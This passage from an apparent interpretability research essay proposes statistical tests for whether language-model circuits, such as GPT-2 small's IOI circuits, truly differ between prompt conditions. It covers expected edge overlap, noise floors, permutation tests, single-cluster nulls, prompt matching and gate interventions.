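Separate prompts also have no order in time, and therefore no power spectrum, so phase randomisation does not carry over. It needs a continuous recording, such as the EEG signals in *Using Information Geometry to Characterize Higher-Order Interactions in EEG* (2025), where the surrogates kept each signal's power spectrum and distribution of values. The tokens within one prompt do have an order, but each position has its own role in the sentence, so 14 tokens are not a sample of a steady process. *Statistical Testing on Directed Graphs by Surrogate Data Generation* (2026) extends surrogates to signals spread over a graph, with wind and temperature maps as a real example. That method takes the graph as given, but for circuits we are unsure of the graph itself.

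The logic of matched nulls still applies to circuits. Comparing sentences with different name orders is like comparing brain scans from two tasks, because the experimenter sets the condition. Clustering unlabelled prompts is more like looking for states in a resting scan, and has the same risk of finding groups that don't exist.

Nobody seems to have published a full version of these tests for language-model circuits, so the steps below are a proposal, based mostly on checks that researchers have used separately.

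### How much overlap to expect from one mechanism

Suppose a model uses the same edges on every prompt. A search finds each of these edges with probability q, independently of the others, and finds no false ones. Both of two searches find a given edge with probability q², and at least one of them finds it with probability 2q − q². The expected Jaccard index is therefore about

$$J \approx \frac{q^2}{2q - q^2} = \frac{q}{2-q}$$

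If each search finds 80% of the edges, the overlap index is about 0.67. If each finds half of them, it is about 0.33, even though the model did the same thing both times. Low overlap alone therefore does not show that the wiring changed.

False edges reduce the overlap further. If the true circuit has 100 edges and each search finds 80 of them plus 20 unrelated false ones from a large pool, the two results share about 64 of 136 distinct edges, an index of 0.47.

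We can also use the formula to work backward from an observed overlap. When Rai and colleagues found circuits from two halves of the same data, the circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.58, which is what the formula gives if each search finds 73% of a common set of edges. An index of 0.58 between the circuits for two variants of a task would therefore not be evidence of separate mechanisms.

The index can also fall somewhat below its expected value by chance. With 100 true edges and q = 0.8, it has a standard deviation of about 0.05 if the edges are independent. But a search that misses an attention head also loses the edges into it, so edges tend to appear and disappear together. If they do this in blocks of ten, the standard deviation is about 0.15, and an index of 0.4 would be within the normal range. Researchers can't work out this spread from the number of edges, so they have to measure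 it.

### Repeating the search within one condition

The first step is to repeat the circuit search on fresh prompts of the same kind, using as many prompts as the comparison between conditions will use. For per-prompt circuits, this could mean changing only the names in a sentence. The differences between the circuits found in these repeats are the noise floor.

The closest published method to the fMRI tests comes from *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026), which likens it to the test-retest checks of neuroscience. The researchers studied 48 image classifiers on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and measured how much the circuits for each type of object differed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Circuits from separate samples of the same style differed by 0.096 on average, and circuits from different styles by 0.501. The researchers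 attributed the gap of 0.405 to the change of style. This gap was larger than the noise in 47 of the 48 classifiers.

Sampling noise can't explain most of that difference. But the result doesn't show that a classifier recognises a sketched horse by a different computation. Sketches have no colour, for example, so neurons that respond to colour could drop out of the circuit while the rest of the process stays the same.

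Subtracting the noise floor can also make two circuits look more alike than they are. Suppose two true circuits of 100 edges share 75, which gives a Jaccard distance (1 minus the index) of 0.4. If each search finds 80% of the edges, the measured distance is 0.57 and the noise floor is 0.33, so subtraction leaves only 0.24. Banerjee and colleagues used a different measure of similarity and had little noise, so this probably matters less for their result. With noisier language-model circuits, comparing the measured distance with the whole range of distances between repeated searches for the same circuit would be safer.

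Repeated searches should also break ties at random. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers to choose the next step in simple logic proofs, then compared an ordinary model with a sparse one, in which 75% of the weights were zero. The models' top ten attention heads overlapped strongly when a fixed rule broke ties in the heads' scores, but much less when ties were broken at random. Suppose, for example, that the same four heads matter in both models and about a thousand others score zero. A rule that fills the other six places in order of layer picks the same six heads both times, so the Jaccard index is 1. Random choices would almost never match, so the index would be about 0.25.

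### Shuffling the condition labels

The second step tests whether circuits differ more between conditions than within them. Researchers calculate the average distance between circuits from different conditions and subtract the average distance between circuits from the same condition. They then shuffle the condition labels among the prompts 999 times, recalculating the difference each time. If the original difference is larger than all 999 shuffled ones, the p-value is 0.001.

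For task circuits, every shuffle requires finding a new circuit for each mixed set of prompts. This takes little compute with methods such as EAP-IG, because researchers can store each prompt's edge scores and average them again. With ACDC, they would have to repeat the whole search.

The shuffles have to respect how the prompts are related. If the sentences come from 15 templates, researchers should shuffle name order within each template, so that the shuffled groups keep the same mix of wordings. This requirement can leave few possible arrangements. Franco and colleagues used an exhaustive permutation test on the correlations they found between circuits and language families. Four languages form six pairs, and shuffling the six distances separately gives 720 arrangements. But each language occurs in three pairs, so the distances aren't independent. Shuffling the languages themselves gives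 only 24 arrangements, so the p-value can't be lower than about 0.04.

Even a highly significant result can come from a single mechanism, if the search works better in one condition than in the other. With detection rates of 80% and 50%, the expected Jaccard index is 0.67 within the first condition and 0.33 within the second, an average of 0.50. Between conditions it is only 0.44, because

$$J_{12} \approx \frac{q_1 q_2}{q_1 + q_2 - q_1 q_2} = \frac{0.4}{0.9}$$

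With enough prompts, a shuffle test would reject the null hypothesis even though the true edges are identical. Shuffling removes the difference in noise between conditions as well as any difference in mechanism, much as phase randomisation removes several properties of a scan at once. To guard against this, researchers can estimate each condition's detection rate from its own repeats, then calculate how much the conditions would overlap if they shared one mechanism. Here, only an overlap index clearly below 0.44 would need another explanation.

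### Comparing clusters with a single cluster

If the groups come from clustering, shuffling the group labels is a circular test, because clustering already puts similar circuits together. Researchers need to compare the real circuits with artificial ones that come from a single cluster. One simple way to generate these is to include each edge independently, with probability equal to the fraction of prompts whose circuits contain it. Researchers would then cluster the artificial circuits in the same way as the real ones and check whether the real groups are further apart than the artificial groups.

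This null model keeps the frequency of every edge and the average size of a circuit, but removes any tendency for edges to appear together. It is too easy to reject. ACC++ works backwards from the output, so if it misses a late head, it also loses everything that feeds only that head. For example, a circuit might have 150 edges, 40 of which belong to a branch that feeds only one late head. If the head's attention is just above the method's cut-off on half of the prompts and just below it on the rest, the circuits will form two perfect clusters, even though the head does almost the same thing every time. A better null model would keep or drop each branch as a whole. Matsui and colleagues shuffled the errors from brain scans in blocks for a similar reason.

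Rai and colleagues used a kind of single-cluster null to choose the number of groups. The gap statistic compares the total spread within k groups, Wₖ, with the spread expected when the data have no clusters, typically because the points are scattered evenly:

$$\text{Gap}(k) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log W_k^{\text{null}}\big] - \log W_k$$

A large gap means the groups are tighter than they would be if the points were evenly scattered. But real circuits could differ from evenly scattered points in many ways without forming clusters, which may be why the method divided sets of two or three task variants into about ten groups.

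Circuits can also change gradually. Rai and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about the contents of eight boxes and found a circuit for each box's position in the list. Circuits for neighbouring positions had Jaccard indices of 0.60 to 0.76, and the index fell steadily with distance, to 0.41 for the first and eighth positions. Transfer weakened in the same way. k-means would divide such a series into groups with arbitrary boundaries.

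### Matching the prompts

Just as head motion can create false changes in connectivity, prompt length can create false changes in circuits. On IOI, ACC++ applies a cut-off of 18% to a head's attention when there are 14 tokens to attend to, and 9% when there are 28. A head that gives a name 12% of its attention would pass only in the longer prompt. Two conditions whose prompts differ in length could therefore have different circuits purely because the cut-off changed.

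Researchers should also match token frequency, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found larger circuits for rarer words. They should match the model's confidence too, because if the model only slightly prefers the right answer, the effects of individual edges may be closer to the cut-off, and the search would then find them less reliably. They could do this by pairing each prompt in one condition with a prompt in the other that has the same length, similar word frequencies and a similar logit difference.

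Token position is harder to match because changing the order of two names also changes their positions. Researchers can separate order from position by adding neutral words to the beginning of some sentences, which moves both names later without changing their order. If the circuits still group by name order, absolute position isn't the cause.

### Testing transfer and changing the gate

The next step is to test how well the circuits transfer to new prompts, using repeated searches within one condition as the benchmark. Researchers can then change the suspected gate directly, which neuroscientists usually can't do.

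Researchers would run the model on a prompt from one condition, replace the gate's value with its value from the other condition, and trace the circuit again. In the earlier two-unit network, changing c from 0 to 1 moves the signal from h₂ to h₁ and reverses the sign of the output. If a language model's circuit switches in the same way, the gate controls the wiring, and one static circuit that includes the gate can describe both conditions. If only some of the edges switch, the conditions must also differ in another way.

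Replacing a gate's value can also disrupt the model in unrelated ways, so this test needs its own control. Researchers could make random changes of the same size at the same place and check that they don't switch the circuit.

Sheng and Fu ran a related experiment on proofs that needed one rule and proofs that combined several. In the sparse model, they removed the components that appeared only in circuits for the multi-rule proofs. Accuracy fell on those proofs but stayed mostly the same on the single-rule ones. This suggests that multi-rule proofs need extra components, not that the model applies each rule differently when it combines them.

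### Positive controls and power

A finding of no difference means little unless these tests can detect a difference that is known to exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked this with small transformers trained on two rules. Mixtures of two tasks are another control, because researchers can choose how common each mechanism is. Rai and colleagues varied the mixture in steps of 10%. With 30% IOI prompts and 70% sequence-completion prompts, the pooled circuit in GPT-2 small was 88% as faithful on IOI as IOI's own circuit. A good test for multiple mechanisms should detect such a mixture.

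Small samples limit what any test can find. If a tenth of a task's prompts use a second mechanism, a random sample of 20 prompts has a 12% chance of including none of them, and a sample of 50 has a 0.5% chance. Recognising those prompts as a separate group takes a larger sample than finding one of them.

Failing to find a difference between two circuits doesn't show that they are equivalent. To show equivalence, researchers need to decide in advance how large a difference they would ignore, such as 0.05 in faithfulness. A 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.03 would then support equivalence. An interval from −0.2 to 0.2 also includes zero, but it is compatible with large differences in either direction.

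### Null models that researchers already use

Existing null models for circuits mostly test whether a circuit is better than a random one. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) develops five tests and applies them to six published circuits, including two that researchers had built into models by hand.

The sufficiency test compares a circuit's faithfulness with that of 100 random circuits. It builds each random circuit by adding random paths from the input to the output until the circuit reaches a chosen size. To pass, a circuit's probability of beating a random one must be significantly above 90%, which requires at least 96 wins out of 100. The IOI circuit passed even against random circuits with 90% of the whole model's edges, which is strong evidence that the choice of edges matters.

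Shi and colleagues also set three stricter tests, and the IOI circuit failed all of them:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts. The tolerance was 10 percentage points, so the circuit had to win on between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence.** After researchers remove the circuit, the rest of the model's score on each prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score. The null comes from shuffling which prompt each score belongs to.
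- **Minimality.** Every edge should matter more than an irrelevant one. To estimate the effect of irrelevant edges, Shi and colleagues added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

The hand-built circuits passed all three tests. About 20% of the IOI circuit's edges could go without much loss of faithfulness.

The equivalence test ignores the size of the differences. A circuit whose logit difference is far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half would pass, while one that recovers 99% of the logit difference on every prompt would fail. The test also treats equivalence as the null hypothesis, so a circuit is more likely to pass if researchers test it on fewer prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real differences.

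Their last test checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing random circuits. The IOI circuit passed, but oddly, removing it did more damage than removing the entire model when they replaced activations with values from corrupted prompts. This did not happen with zero ablation, so the damage from removing a circuit is weak evidence by itself.

Li and Subramani used a stricter control for this kind of test. They removed random parts from outside the circuit, matched to it in number and type, and measured

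$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random parts} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the full model}}$$

Matching the control to the circuit by component type matters because an MLP block does much more than a single attention head. But this isn't always possible. The addition circuits for Llama-3.2-3B contained all 28 of the model's MLP blocks, which left none for the control.

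Biologists study wiring with another kind of null, random graphs in which every node keeps its original number of incoming and outgoing edges. Network-motif analysis counts small patterns in the real network, such as the feedforward loop, in which A feeds B and C, and B also feeds C. It then compares those counts with the counts in the random graphs. Researchers can apply this to attribution graphs, but the random edges must also run from earlier layers to later ones. Otherwise, the absence of cycles would look like a finding, even though the architecture makes cycles impossible.

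A surplus of feedforward loops would also be unsurprising in a transformer, because A's output stays in the residual stream and can reach C directly as well as through B. We can't use motif counts to determine whether two prompts use the same circuit, because two graphs with no features in common could contain the same number of loops.

| Null model | What it preserves | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
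| Random circuits built from paths | Number of edges; connection from input to output | Is the circuit more faithful than a random one? |
| Scores shuffled between prompts | Each set of scores | Does the rest of the model still carry information about the task? |
| Random path added to the circuit | The original circuit | Does the circuit contain unnecessary edges? |
| Random parts matched by number and type | How much of the model is removed | Does the task depend on these parts in particular? |
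| Random graphs with the same connections per node | Number of edges in and out of each node; order of layers | Is a small wiring pattern unusually common? |
| Random groups of prompts | Number of groups | Does grouping by circuit reveal more than any split would? |

Only the last null bears directly on whether different prompts have different circuits. Rai and colleagues used it as a control for their clusters.

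### What remains to be tested for IOI

Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's IOI circuits form two clusters, one for each name order. Several of the steps are still missing for this result:

| Step | Done for the GPT-2 small clusters? |
|---|---|
| Repeat the search within a condition | Partly: 100 sentences per template and name order, but no noise threshold |
| Shuffle the condition labels | No, only for the language correlations |
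| Compare with a single cluster | No |
| Match the prompts | Partly: same templates and only correct answers, but not confidence |
| Test transfer on new prompts | Yes, by Rai and colleagues with a different search method |
| Change the suspected gate | No |
| Include a positive control and state the power | No |

Shuffling the labels would probably add little. The clusters match name order so closely across thousands of sentences that random labels would almost never match as well. The circuits that ACC++ finds in GPT-2 small therefore very likely depend on name order. It is still unclear whether the computation also depends on name order, or whether name order just moves some heads across the method's cut-off.

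Comparing circuits by their edges may exaggerate the difference between the clusters. Franco and colleagues compared a typical circuit from each cluster and found that the signals into a layer 3 head in the first closely matched those into a layer 4 head in the second. The two heads seem to receive similar information, but their edges count as entirely different. The clusters also became clearer as the researchers described the circuits in more detail, from heads and MLP layers to edges and then to the channels within each edge. Finer descriptions can reveal real differences, but they also make identical computations more likely to look different.

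The transfer results are also inconclusive, because the circuits for the two name orders transferred in only one direction. Changing the gate would be more informative. In the earlier sentence about Jack and Kelly, the name mover head attends to "Kelly" because the mark on "Kelly" as a second item matches a signal at the final "to". Researchers could add the same mark to "Daniel" in the sentence about Justin and Daniel, where "Justin" is correct. If the head then attends more to "Daniel", it follows the same rule in both kinds of sentence, and only the marks differ. If its attention doesn't change, they could also copy the matching signal to the final "to". If the head then attends more to "Daniel", that signal is the gate, and researchers would next need to find what sets it differently for the two name orders.
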